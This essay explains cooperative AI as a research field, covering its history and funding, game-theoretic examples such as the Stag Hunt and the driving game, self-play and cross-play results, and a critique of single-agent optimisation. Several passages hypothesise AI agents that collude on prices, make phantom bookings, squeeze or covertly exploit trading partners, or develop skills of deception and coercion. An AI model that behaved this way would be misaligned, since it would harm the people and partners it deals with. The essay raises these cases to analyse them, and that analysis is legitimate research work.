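# Cooperative AI as a research posture: its claims, and how it differs from competitive and single-agent approaches

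## What cooperative AI is and where it came from

Cooperative AI is a field of artificial intelligence research that aims to help people, machines and organisations find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its present shape. Seven of the eight researchers who wrote it were at the AI company DeepMind, and the other, Allan Dafoe, was at the University of Oxford. The paper's examples include self-driving cars sharing a road, translation software that lets strangers trade, and governments preparing for a pandemic. In each case, all the parties could do better than they do now, but they find it hard to get there.

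Cooperative AI is a research posture more than a theory. It takes a position on which problems deserve attention, in what settings researchers should build and test systems, and what should count as success. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that a research field expresses "a bet about where productive conversations lie". They are betting that existing work lacks a common goal for its scattered lines of research, a shared theory and vocabulary, and regular exchange with the biologists, economists and political scientists who have studied cooperation for much longer.

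An obvious complaint is that cooperative AI has no clear boundaries. It includes work from multi-agent systems (research on several interacting programs), human-computer interaction, auction design and machine translation, which were already established fields. Dafoe and colleagues reply that nobody learns much from hearing that biology is applied chemistry, and that a field is justified by the conversations it starts. That seems right about overlap, but it doesn't show that this particular field will be productive. That depends on its underlying claims, some of which experiments can test. Dafoe and colleagues do draw one firm boundary. They take the preferences of all parties as given and ask how those parties can reach a better outcome together, which excludes most of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to want what its user intends.

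### Games, payoffs and joint gains

Cooperative AI takes its vocabulary from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. That value can reflect things other than money, including concern for others. A strategy is a plan for choosing actions. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

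A joint gain is an outcome that leaves some of those involved better off and none worse off than the alternative. A group can settle into an equilibrium that leaves joint gains unrealized and stay there, because each member is already making the best available reply to what the others are doing.

Games differ in how far the players' interests agree:

- In a common-interest game, whatever is better for one participant is better for all. Two drivers who meet on a road without rules both want to keep to matching sides, and neither cares which side it is.
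- In a mixed-motive game, interests partly agree and partly conflict. If the same two drivers reach a gap wide enough for one car, both want to avoid a crash, and each would like the other to give way.
- In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Chess is the standard example. Two players of such a game have no joint gain to find, so they have nothing to cooperate about.

Even where interests agree almost completely, cooperation can fail. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. It takes two to catch a stag, while either hunter can catch a hare alone. The first number in each cell is the row hunter's payoff:

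| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunts stag** | 1, 1 | -1.2, 0 |
| **Hunts hare** | 0, -1.2 | 0, 0 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, because a hunter who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0 in the first case and from 0 to −1.2 in the second. The stag equilibrium is better for both, but whether a hunter should aim for it depends on what the other will do. If the other hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag gives an average payoff of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1.2) = 2.2*p* − 1.2, while hunting hare gives 0 for certain. Stag is the better choice only if *p* exceeds 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55.

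Because the threshold is just above one half, a hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and puts the odds at fifty-fifty, expects to lose 0.1 by hunting stag and sensibly hunts hare. The other hunter reasons the same way. Neither is selfish or confused, and both know all the payoffs. Strictly speaking, the game is mixed-motive, because if one of them has to hunt stag alone, each would prefer it to be the other, but they agree completely on the best outcome. They have no way to settle on one equilibrium instead of the other, a problem that game theorists call equilibrium selection.

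Here, talk is enough for the hunters to coordinate. If one says "stag" and the other believes it, the other's best reply is to hunt stag, which makes stag the speaker's best choice too. The speaker also has no reason to lie, since a hunter who goes after hare gets 0 whatever the other does. Dafoe and colleagues concede that the analysis becomes more complicated once each hunter reasons about the other's reasoning.

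### Four capabilities

Other situations need other remedies, which Dafoe and colleagues sort into four capabilities that AI research could build into machines or into tools for people.

Understanding means taking proper account of the consequences of one's actions, how others will behave, and the beliefs and preferences behind that behaviour. For example, a driver shows understanding by noticing that a pedestrian hurrying towards the kerb is looking at a phone and has probably not seen the car. The definition deliberately leaves open how an agent does this, so a habit that evolution or training has fitted to other people's behaviour counts as much as explicit reasoning.

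Communication is the sharing of information and intentions, as when two friends compare calendars to find a time to meet. It requires enough common ground for the listener to interpret the message. It also becomes harder as interests diverge, because the speaker may then gain by misleading the listener.

Commitment is the ability to make promises or threats that others have reason to believe. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a driver who blocks the cars behind while waiting for a parking space. The driver would gladly let them pass if none of them would take the space, but the drivers behind have no way to commit to that, so everyone loses time. Better information would not help much, because everyone already understands the situation.

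Finally, institutions are shared rules, norms or bodies that change each participant's incentives. For example, online marketplaces publish buyers' ratings, so a seller who could otherwise cheat a stranger without penalty risks losing other customers who read the review.

The first two capabilities address a lack of information, while commitment addresses the temptation to break an agreement even when everyone is well informed. Institutions can supply whichever of these three is missing. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Dafoe and colleagues cite, conjectures that designing institutions is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem, because it means changing the game and not just playing it well. Researchers who work on institutions also tend to take a planner's view and ask how a whole population can do better, whereas those who work on understanding usually ask how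 one agent can do better among others.

### From multi-agent research to a field with a foundation

Researchers had worked on much of this for decades. In the 1970s and 1980s they used game theory and evolutionary programming to simulate groups of interacting agents. During the 1990s and early 2000s they turned to practical problems with many parties, such as markets, auctions and disaster response. In 1997 the computer scientist Sarit Kraus argued that the field should draw on other disciplines to study mixed motives as well as pure common interest. The 2020 paper uses, with acknowledgement, her way of organising the subject by degree of common interest, number and kind of agents, and cost of communication.

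The subject was not new in 2020, but the circumstances had changed. Machine learning had advanced very quickly, and its most famous results with more than one agent came from two-player contests such as go, poker and StarCraft II. Dafoe and colleagues also argued that timing mattered, because cooperation depends on vocabularies, norms and protocols established earlier. A society that deploys AI systems widely before thinking about these may lock itself into a poor equilibrium, like hunters who have always hunted hare. The argument is plausible, although it leaves open how hard a bad convention would be to undo later.

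*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) had a first draft by August 2019. On 12 December 2020, Graepel, Dafoe and others held a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop opened with Graepel and Dafoe's talk of the same title, and the paper came out three days later.

In 2021 Dafoe and three of his co-authors, Yoram Bachrach, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel, joined Gillian Hadfield and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz to make the case to a wider scientific audience. Their *Nature* comment, *Cooperative AI*, called on scientists to reconceive AI as "deeply social". In its opening, which The Living Library's *Cooperative AI* reprints, they accuse the field of "a kind of methodological individualism" because the standard problem in introductory textbooks is a solitary machine in an environment without other agents. They accept that this was a sensible place to begin, since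 an agent, like an infant, has to master its surroundings first. But they object that the field stayed there, and that even its work with several agents mostly concerned games in which nobody can gain except at another's expense. According to a summary by the University of Waterloo, where Larson teaches, the six instead wanted research on cooperative games, norms, and social tools and infrastructure, in partnership with fields from psychology to law.

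GovAI, the governance institute that Dafoe led, says in its summary *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the paper resulted in a $15 million foundation. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, began work in 2021 with a funding commitment from Macroscopic Ventures. It funds work meant to make advanced AI more cooperatively intelligent, for everyone's benefit. Cooperative intelligence means, roughly, the ability to find and secure mutual gains with many kinds of partner in many kinds of situation. Four of the six people who wrote the *Nature* comment are trustees, and Larson is an adviser. The people who made the case for cooperative AI therefore also direct a good part of the money for testing it, which is common in young fields and a reason to look for evidence from outside the group.

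The foundation's early grants included $500,000 for Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, which works on the game theory of advanced machine agents, and £166,370 for Jakob Foerster's group at Oxford, which studies agents that learn alongside other learners. In 2024 it awarded new grants worth £657,000 (Tilli, 2025). Tilli, then the foundation's associate director, writes in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that many of the projects are still running and that it is too early to judge their long-term effect.

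The subject matter has changed as AI has. The researchers who wrote about it in 2020 came mostly from deep learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), and many of their examples were agents in games. Attention has since shifted towards language-model agents that act for different owners. In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation's staff and outside researchers published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a study of dangers that the foundation's *New Report* presents as distinct from those that single agents pose. The theory has changed less. At the foundation's August 2026 summer school, Caspar Oesterheld of the research organisation Redwood Research spoke about equilibrium selection, the stag hunters' problem, now for AI agents that face several possible bargains. According to the foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*, he proposed interventions that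 help whichever equilibrium the agents end up in, and better reasoning by language models about questions such as fair bargaining.

In June 2026 a group of funders, including the Cooperative AI Foundation, offered up to $10 million for research on large populations of interacting agents, with single grants of up to $1 million. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives as one reason that most safety evaluations analyse models in isolation. The foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which contains the terms of the call, notes that most current multi-agent systems are teams directed by a single owner, and that the setting that matters most to cooperative AI, where agents of different owners meet on shared infrastructure, is only beginning to appear.

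By most measures the field is still small. The 2026 summer school had 45 participants. The Cooperative AI Foundation received 240 applications for its 2026 doctoral fellowships, 35% more than for the first cohort, and chose 14 fellows, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) reports that the foundation's first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, was due to arrive from the UK AI Security Institute that autumn. The foundation's advertisement for the post, *Chief Executive Officer*, says that because AI has advanced faster than the founders expected, even the foundation's "foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means may need to evolve".

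### What the posture claims

Under the general call for more work on cooperation lie several separate claims. A reader could accept some of them and reject others.

1. Winning zero-sum games is a poor model for most of what AI systems will have to do, because most real situations contain some joint gain.
2. An agent that learns as if nothing around it responds can fail once it is among agents that adapt.
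3. Aligning each AI system with its own user does not settle how several parties with different interests should deal with one another.
4. Useful experience accumulates in groups, so a community of learners can reach what a single learner would not.
5. Coordination is a problem of its own, and agents that are competent alone may still fail with partners they have never met.
6. Where interests partly conflict, agents also need trust, credible commitments and institutions.
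7. Cooperative intelligence is an ability that researchers can define, measure and train.
8. Researchers can advance this ability faster than the closely related skills of deception, collusion and coercion.

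## Why winning zero-sum games is a poor model for AI

Researchers in cooperative AI have two objections to treating machine learning's successes in contests such as chess and go as a model for the rest of AI. First, two-player zero-sum games have mathematical properties that almost no other games share, so a training method can succeed in them for reasons that do not apply to other games. Second, such games are rare in the real world. The evidence for the first objection is much stronger.

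### Why self-play works in a two-player contest

In matching pennies, each of two players shows heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. An opponent can win every round against a player who always shows heads. A player who chooses at random, with even odds, averages 0 against any opponent. Nobody can guarantee a higher average, because the opponent can randomise too. Game theorists call the strategy with the best worst-case result the minimax strategy.

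In a two-player zero-sum game, the minimax strategy is also an equilibrium strategy, as Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) prove in *Lecture 12*. Suppose that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium and gives the first player a payoff of *v*. The second player is already making its best reply, which is the worst reply for the first player. Any other reply would leave the first player with at least *v*, so the first player's strategy guarantees *v*. No strategy guarantees more, because the second player's strategy limits the first player to *v*. Each player's equilibrium strategy is therefore a minimax strategy. Conversely, any two minimax strategies, one for each player, form an equilibrium. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has such a pair, provided that the players may randomise.

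In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, because whether a strategy is minimax does not depend on which strategy the opponent has adopted. If the game has several equilibria, each player can choose a strategy from a different one, and the result is still an equilibrium with the same payoffs.

Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, suits two-player zero-sum games well because the agent only needs to reach an equilibrium, and any one will do. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that in a balanced game, the agent will then not lose on average, whatever its opponent does.

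In practice the guarantee is weaker than this. An agent that learns only to beat its current self can cycle between strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who moves to paper, then scissors, then rock. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that in such games the average of the agent's strategies over training approaches the equilibrium while the latest strategy keeps cycling, so keeping only the last version is a mistake. Sources disagree about whether convergence is proved for games such as chess and Go, where nothing is hidden from the players. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, treats it as proved, while Garrido-Merchán limits the theoretical result to idealised agents that store a separate value for every position and regards the success of neural networks as an empirical finding.

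A strong agent can also be far from minimax play. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without any human data on a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy. Its average score against top human players, corrected for luck, was 78%. The researchers then trained a second agent solely to beat DORA, and it won 90.5% of their games. Still, in a two-player zero-sum game, developers can at least direct extra training and computation at a single safe target, the minimax strategy.

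### What breaks when both players can gain

In the earlier example of two drivers on a road without rules, each driver gets a payoff of 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise.

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Keeping left together and keeping right together are both equilibria, and each gives both players the highest possible payoff. But they are not interchangeable, because if one player keeps left while the other keeps right, both get nothing.

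Two agents trained separately by self-play can learn different conventions, one keeping left and the other keeping right. Each scores a perfect 1 with copies of itself, but both score 0 when paired with each other. If a fraction *q* of training runs produce left-keepers, two separately trained agents score *q*² + (1 − *q*)² on average. This average has a minimum of 0.5, when both conventions are equally likely, and reaches 1 only when every run produces the same convention. More self-play would not help, because each agent already scores perfectly with its copies. The failure appears only in cross-play, which means testing an agent with partners that trained separately.

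Caution doesn't help much either. The minimax strategy in the driving game is to toss a coin, which earns 0.5 on average against any partner. That is half of what two drivers with a shared rule would get. In matching pennies, a player gives up nothing by playing minimax against a competent opponent, who would have held the player to 0 anyway.

Agents trained separately do settle on incompatible conventions. In the traffic experiment of *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), agents steered towards their goals while seeing only nearby traffic, and received a penalty of 5 for hitting another agent. Across twenty separate training runs of 800,000 episodes each, some runs ended with agents keeping left and others with agents keeping right. Language is a larger example. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that agents which learned to talk only among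 themselves would almost certainly not arrive at English, even with unlimited computing power.

DORA provides the best comparison because its developers applied essentially the same method to two-player and seven-player Diplomacy. The seven-player game is formally zero-sum, since the players divide a fixed total of points. But players need allies to get far, and an attack works only if one player's order to support it exactly matches another's order to advance. A player as good as the rest would score one seventh, or 14.3%. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, scored 11%, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. When an agent from one DORA training run played with six copies of an agent from another, it scored only 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which run supplied the single agent. The agents from each run had apparently learned their own way of cooperating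 and did badly among players that had learned a different one.

The safety of self-play depends as much on having only two players as on the game being zero-sum. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) tested self-play in two small symmetric zero-sum games with more than two players, and no version consistently secured an equal share in the worst case. Self-play has worked in six-player poker, but that game gives players little opportunity to help one another.

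There is some evidence that self-play can also work outside zero-sum games. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained language models by self-play on a negotiation game that could be scored as cooperative, competitive or anything in between. The models' scores rose 14 to 17 times when they played themselves, and 2.5 to 6 times when they played with people. A likely reason is that language models start out with English and many human conventions, so self-play has less room to invent a private code. The smaller gain with people fits the idea that part of the improvement worked only between copies, although the two comparisons may not be like for like. This suggests that private codes are the most severe problem for agents that learn from scratch.

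### How common pure conflict is

To show that pure conflict is rare, Dafoe and colleagues use a taxonomy that Robinson and Goforth popularised. It covers the simplest games, in which two players each choose between two actions, giving four possible outcomes. Each player ranks the outcomes from best to worst without ties. There are 24 possible rankings for each player, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 payoff tables. Relabelling either player's actions doesn't change the game, so each game appears in four of these tables, leaving 144 distinct games.

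Dafoe and colleagues write that the overwhelming majority of two-player games with two options each contain some common interest, but they don't count the exceptions. If each player strictly ranks the four outcomes, one player has 24 possible rankings, and exactly one ranking for the other player completely reverses each of them. That gives 24 payoff tables of pure conflict, or 6 games once tables that differ only in the order of their rows or columns are merged. By the same arithmetic, the players' rankings agree completely in another 6. The remaining 132 of the 144 games, or 92%, combine common and conflicting interests.

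The mixed games differ considerably. An older version of the list has 78 games because it ignores which player is which. According to *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015), the players agree on the best outcome in 21 of those games and disagree in 57, so even when both can gain, they often want different outcomes. Not every game with common interests poses the driving problem. *TMGBench* (2024) counts 108 of the 144 games with a single equilibrium, 18 with two and 18 with none, excluding equilibria in which players randomise. In larger games, the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

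The weakness of the argument is that the taxonomy gives all 144 cases equal weight, though some may occur more often than others. Dafoe and colleagues offer only their belief that pure conflict is relatively rare in practice. Their two other arguments are better. First, when there are three players, two of them can usually gain by acting together, even if only against the third. Second, a deal may be possible even when two players rank the outcomes in opposite orders. Suppose that one outcome gives Ann 1 and Bob 0, while another gives Ann 0 and Bob 10. Ann prefers the first and Bob the second, but if Bob can pay Ann 2 for agreeing to the second, they end up with 2 and 8, and both are better off than under the first.

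These arguments show that parties nearly always share some interest, but not that the shared interest is large. Two firms bidding for the same contract would both like to avoid a lawsuit, but a model that treats them as pure rivals may still work well for most purposes. Zero-sum play is a poorer model when the parties could gain more together relative to what they are competing for, and rankings can't measure that.

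Dafoe and colleagues also tried to measure where researchers' attention goes. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort multi-agent papers by whether the parties' interests were common, mixed or conflicting, then looked at which of these papers other researchers cited. Work on conflicting interests received around 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

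This keyword count can show a difference between fields, and a gap of this size probably isn't an artifact of the method. It can't show that machine learning was mostly about conflict, because 85 to 90% of the citations were to other work. The count also measures citations, not research effort, and someone who cites a go-playing program may only be acknowledging a landmark in deep learning. The word "chess" also more reliably picks up the conflicts that computer scientists study than those that interest economists, such as price wars.

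Nobody appears to have repeated the count since 2020. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which describes training environments for mixed-motive games, comes closest. It remarks that benchmarks for learning agents have historically been either fully cooperative or strictly competitive, with less systematic coverage of the games in between. It gives no figures for this, but the remark fits what Dafoe and colleagues noticed in 2020, that researchers were turning to games of pure common interest such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game. If so, the complaint that the field is obsessed with contests is out of date, and the neglected games are the mixed-motive ones, which make up 132 of the 144 games.

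### What competition contributes

Research on contests has still been useful for cooperation. One example is counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind the strongest poker programs. The program plays against itself and, at each decision, keeps a running total for each action of how much better it would have done by choosing that action. It weights each situation by how likely the other player and the cards were to lead to it. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, and in a two-player zero-sum game its average strategy approaches an equilibrium.

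Dafoe and colleagues note that later researchers used this method to improve agents in mixed-motive games. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) combined the broader technique of regret minimisation with a model trained on human games, and their agent ranked in the top 2% of human players on a popular website. However, Garrido-Merchán explains that outside special classes of game, such methods have a weaker guarantee. They are sure to reach only a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action throughout, and that pattern may be poor for every player.

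Rivalry also gives agents a reason to keep learning, because as each side improves, the other faces a harder problem. Advocates of cooperation accept this. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) define cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids harmful ones, and they accept that competition between individuals can be part of it.

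A bolder view is that competition produces cooperation by itself. If cheats lose business and fair dealers prosper, selection will favour fair dealing without any research programme. The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

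Repeated meetings can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose that after every round the pair meets again with probability *d*, and that one player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Against such a partner, steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − *d*) on average, while defecting from the start earns 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so cooperation does at least as well when *d* is 1/2 or more. This works only if partners can recognise one another, since a defector that returns under a new name earns 5 every time. Reputation can take the place of repeated meetings. If players meet once and refuse to cooperate with known defectors, a habitual defector earns 1 from those who know its record and 5 from the rest. When a share *k* of partners know, it averages 5 − 4*k*, which is less than a cooperator's 3 only if *k* is more than 1/2.

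Even when all this holds, cooperation may not emerge, because a population in which everyone always defects is also stable. If *d* = 0.9, a pair meets ten times on average. Two conditional cooperators then earn 30 each and two defectors earn 10 each, while in a mixed pair the defector earns 14 and the cooperator 9. If partners meet at random, conditional cooperators do better than defectors only when they make up more than 1/17 of the population (about 6%). Competition therefore spreads conditional cooperation above that share and eliminates it below.

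It is unclear whether AI agents will meet these conditions once companies deploy them. They might, because software agents can keep complete records, platforms can give them lasting accounts, and they may deal with one another many times a day. But an operator can easily rename, copy or restart an agent, and an update may change the behaviour that earned it a good reputation. Trivedi and colleagues add that AI systems can change within days while organisations and laws take months or years, so whoever keeps the records and punishes cheats may be far behind. Where the conditions do hold, they can also help sellers' pricing algorithms jointly keep prices high. The argument rests mostly on reasoning so far, because agents with different owners are only beginning to meet on shared infrastructure. But competition does not produce lasting identities and reliable records. Somebody has to provide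 them, which largely undermines the claim that competition is enough.

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested another route, in which rivalry between groups encourages cooperation inside them. They took the idea from research on people, which suggests that repeated meetings and group rivalry sustain cooperation together when neither does so reliably alone. Six agents, all running the same small language model, played repeated prisoner's dilemmas under neutral labels, "action a" and "action b", and could leave a match early. In one condition every agent played every other for its own score. In another, two teams of three competed and agents met only members of the rival team. The last condition combined the two, with teams competing and everyone playing everyone. The researchers ran each condition five times per model, and the agents cooperated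 in these shares of rounds:

| Model | Repeated play only | Group rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

In two of the three models, combining rivalry with repeated play worked best, while rivalry alone did no better than repeated play alone. Cogito was the exception, and Tonini and Galke suspect that it understood the game poorly, since it did worse on questions about the rules and the state of play.

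The rise in cooperation is hard to attribute to rivalry because the agents' instructions also differed between conditions. Agents were told to seek the highest personal score in the first condition, the highest group score in the second, and both in the third. Under the payoffs in the prompt, a round between teammates adds 6 to the team's total if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. An agent that cares about the team's score should therefore cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does, so it no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma. The rivalry-only condition also had no matches between teammates. In the combined condition, 6 of the 15 matches were between teammates, so an agent playing for its team had some reason to cooperate in the first round, before it knew which team its opponent was on. That may be why the two models cooperated more in that round too. A cleaner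 experiment would give all the agents the same goal and vary only whether a rival team existed.

Qwen3 and Phi4 directed most of their extra cooperation at teammates. That helps little when agents work for different owners and share no team score.

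## Why an agent optimised alone can fail among agents that adapt

Contests include an opponent, but much of AI research assumes a single agent working on a task in a world with fixed rules. Cooperative AI's second claim is that an agent designed this way can fail once people and other machines start responding to it.

### Intelligence as success in many environments

The most general form of the single-agent picture is a definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and settled on one of their own, in which intelligence is how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments.

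In their model, the agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. With biased coins, a good agent will notice the pattern and change its guess.

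They then turned this definition into a formula for the intelligence Υ of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ whose probabilities a computer could calculate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. By this measure, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it collects reward across all these environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. Nobody can calculate an exact score, since no program can compute K in general.

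Trivedi and colleagues cite this definition as a source of what they call the solipsistic approach, which is to design an AI system as if nothing in the world responds to it. This is a little unfair, because in Legg and Hutter's model an environment's next response may depend on everything the agent has done so far. The environment could be a shopkeeper who remembers that the agent cheated him and refuses to serve it again.

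The definition does have narrower limits. It scores every agent on the same list of environments with the same weights, so a rival trained specifically to beat one agent gets no extra weight in that agent's score. The list contains only environments that a computer could calculate, but no computer could run the agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI. The list therefore generally excludes worlds that contain a second AIXI, where the best agent would face its equal. The formula also counts only the agent's own reward, so an agent that cheats the shopkeeper and is never caught scores as well as one that earns the same reward by fair trade.

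### From fixed rules to a Markov game

Researchers mostly use a more specific model, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and two rules. The first rule, P, gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. The second, R, gives the reward. A policy specifies how the agent acts in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight.

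The assumption that the transition function P and the reward function R do not depend on the policy is very useful. It means that a best policy exists, that learning algorithms can provably approach it, and that researchers can use records of past behaviour to estimate how well a new policy would do.

A single-agent model can represent other agents only as part of the environment's rules. Suppose a self-driving car learns to pull out at a busy junction where nine in ten oncoming drivers brake to let it in. It treats this 90% success rate as a fixed property of the junction. If thousands of such cars start pulling out, oncoming drivers may tire of braking, or they may learn to brake earlier. Either response would change the success rate, even though the physics of the junction stayed the same.

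Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already called this view "solipsistic" because it fixes the behaviour of every agent except one. He proposed using the Markov game, which dates back to Lloyd Shapley's work in 1953. In a Markov game, each agent has its own actions and reward rule, and the next state depends on what all the agents do. An agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process if all the others keep their policies fixed, but that process changes when they change their policies.

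A Markov game therefore has no single best policy, because each agent's best policy depends on the policies of the others. Theory can offer at most an equilibrium. Every finite Markov game has at least one, but it may have several, and some may be much worse than others for everyone. Littman's algorithm dealt with two agents whose goals were directly opposed, a case where having several equilibria does no harm.

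### What changes after deployment

The theory is old, and Trivedi and colleagues are criticising research practice. They say mainstream AI research makes three assumptions: that the world does not depend on the policy, that the world will be the same after training as before, and that there is only one agent, with other people and machines as objects for it to predict.

Trivedi and colleagues find these assumptions at each stage of building a language model. Developers train it on a fixed body of text, adjust it against a frozen reward model (a program that stands in for human judges), and compare it with competitors on fixed tests. The text, reward model and tests do not change in response as the system improves. Trivedi and colleagues grant that researchers also build environments with many agents, but argue that this work still plays only a minor part in producing the leading models.

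The first assumption matters most to Trivedi and colleagues' argument. They are concerned with changes that the system itself provokes, rather than independent changes such as the seasons, which engineers have long had methods for handling. In their imagined example, three restaurant-booking systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings so that their users are sure of a table. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems treat the phantom demand as real. That evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people cannot eat out, although each system has pursued its objective without error.

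One way to measure this failure is to take the score a policy would earn under the historical rules and subtract the score it earns once others have responded to it. A large gap means that tests on past data overstated how well the policy would do.

### When exploitation defeats itself

Trivedi and colleagues argue that optimisation can be self-undermining, meaning that a change that improves the score in training can lower it in deployment.

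For example, an agent might buy and sell for its owner, with a setting *x*, from 0 to 1, that controls how hard it squeezes its trading partners. Ordinary trade is worth 10, and squeezing adds up to 4 more, so in training, where the partners never react, the agent scores 10 + 4*x*. In deployment, some partners leave. If the share that leaves is *kx*, the agent loses that share of its ordinary trade and scores 10(1 − *kx*) + 4*x*.

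| Squeezing, *x* | Training | Deployment, *k* = 0.2 | Deployment, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| 1 | 14 | 12 | 8 |

When *k* is 0.6, training leads the agent to the worst available policy. Full squeeze looks best in training, with an expected payoff of 14, but the agent gets only 8 in deployment and would have got 10 by leaving its partners alone. When *k* is 0.2, the agent still gets less than it expected, but squeezing earns it more than leaving its partners alone would. A gap between training and deployment is therefore not enough to make optimisation self-undermining.

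The chain rule from calculus separates two effects of turning up the dial. The direct effect, with the partners' behaviour held fixed, is to raise the score by 4 per unit of the dial. But turning up the dial also makes partners leave at rate *k*, and each unit of lost partners lowers the score by 10, so the indirect effect is −10*k*. The total effect is 4 − 10*k*, which is negative when *k* is greater than 0.4.

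Trivedi and colleagues' general proof has the same structure. They assume that the other agents respond in their own best interests, that these responses change smoothly with the policy, that the policy would do better if nobody reacted, and that the reactions hurt the agent that provoked them. If the reactions are also large enough, their harm outweighs the direct benefit of further training, which then makes the deployed system worse.

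The result is correct, but it follows largely from its assumptions, since reactions from others that are both harmful and large will do more harm than good. The proof shows what can happen, but not how often real reactions are past the break-even point. The abstract of *Position* (Trivedi and colleagues) on the conference website says that a solipsistic superintelligence "cannot guarantee" cooperation. The mathematics supports this wording better than it supports the title's claim that such a system is "unlikely to be cooperative".

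The size of *k* depends on whether partners notice that the agent is exploiting them, whether they have somewhere else to go, and whether they would lose more by leaving than by staying. Where one company controls the only marketplace, *k* may be close to zero. Trivedi and colleagues expect the problem to grow as agents become more capable, because deeper exploitation gives others a stronger reason to adapt. This is plausible, but a more capable agent may also be better at hiding its exploitation or at exploiting only those who cannot leave, either of which would lower *k*.

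Others may also adapt in the exploiter's favour. If drivers learn that a certain make of car never gives way, they may start giving way to it, and its aggression then works better after deployment than before. This indirect effect benefits the car, so its aggression doesn't undermine itself, but everyone else on the road is worse off.

In the Stag Hunt, a system can do harm even without a gap. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter joins in with a probability above about 0.55. An AI hunter that trains alone always loses 1.2 by hunting stag and loses nothing by hunting hare, so it learns to hunt hare. Suppose 60% of a population hunt stag, and people meet at random and drift towards whichever option has the higher payoff. Hunting stag has an average payoff of 2.2 × 0.6 − 1.2 = 0.12, so the population is moving towards the better equilibrium. If these AI hunters replace 15% of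 the stag hunters and 15% of the hare hunters, the share hunting stag falls to 51% and the average payoff from hunting stag falls to about −0.08. The remaining people now drift towards hare.

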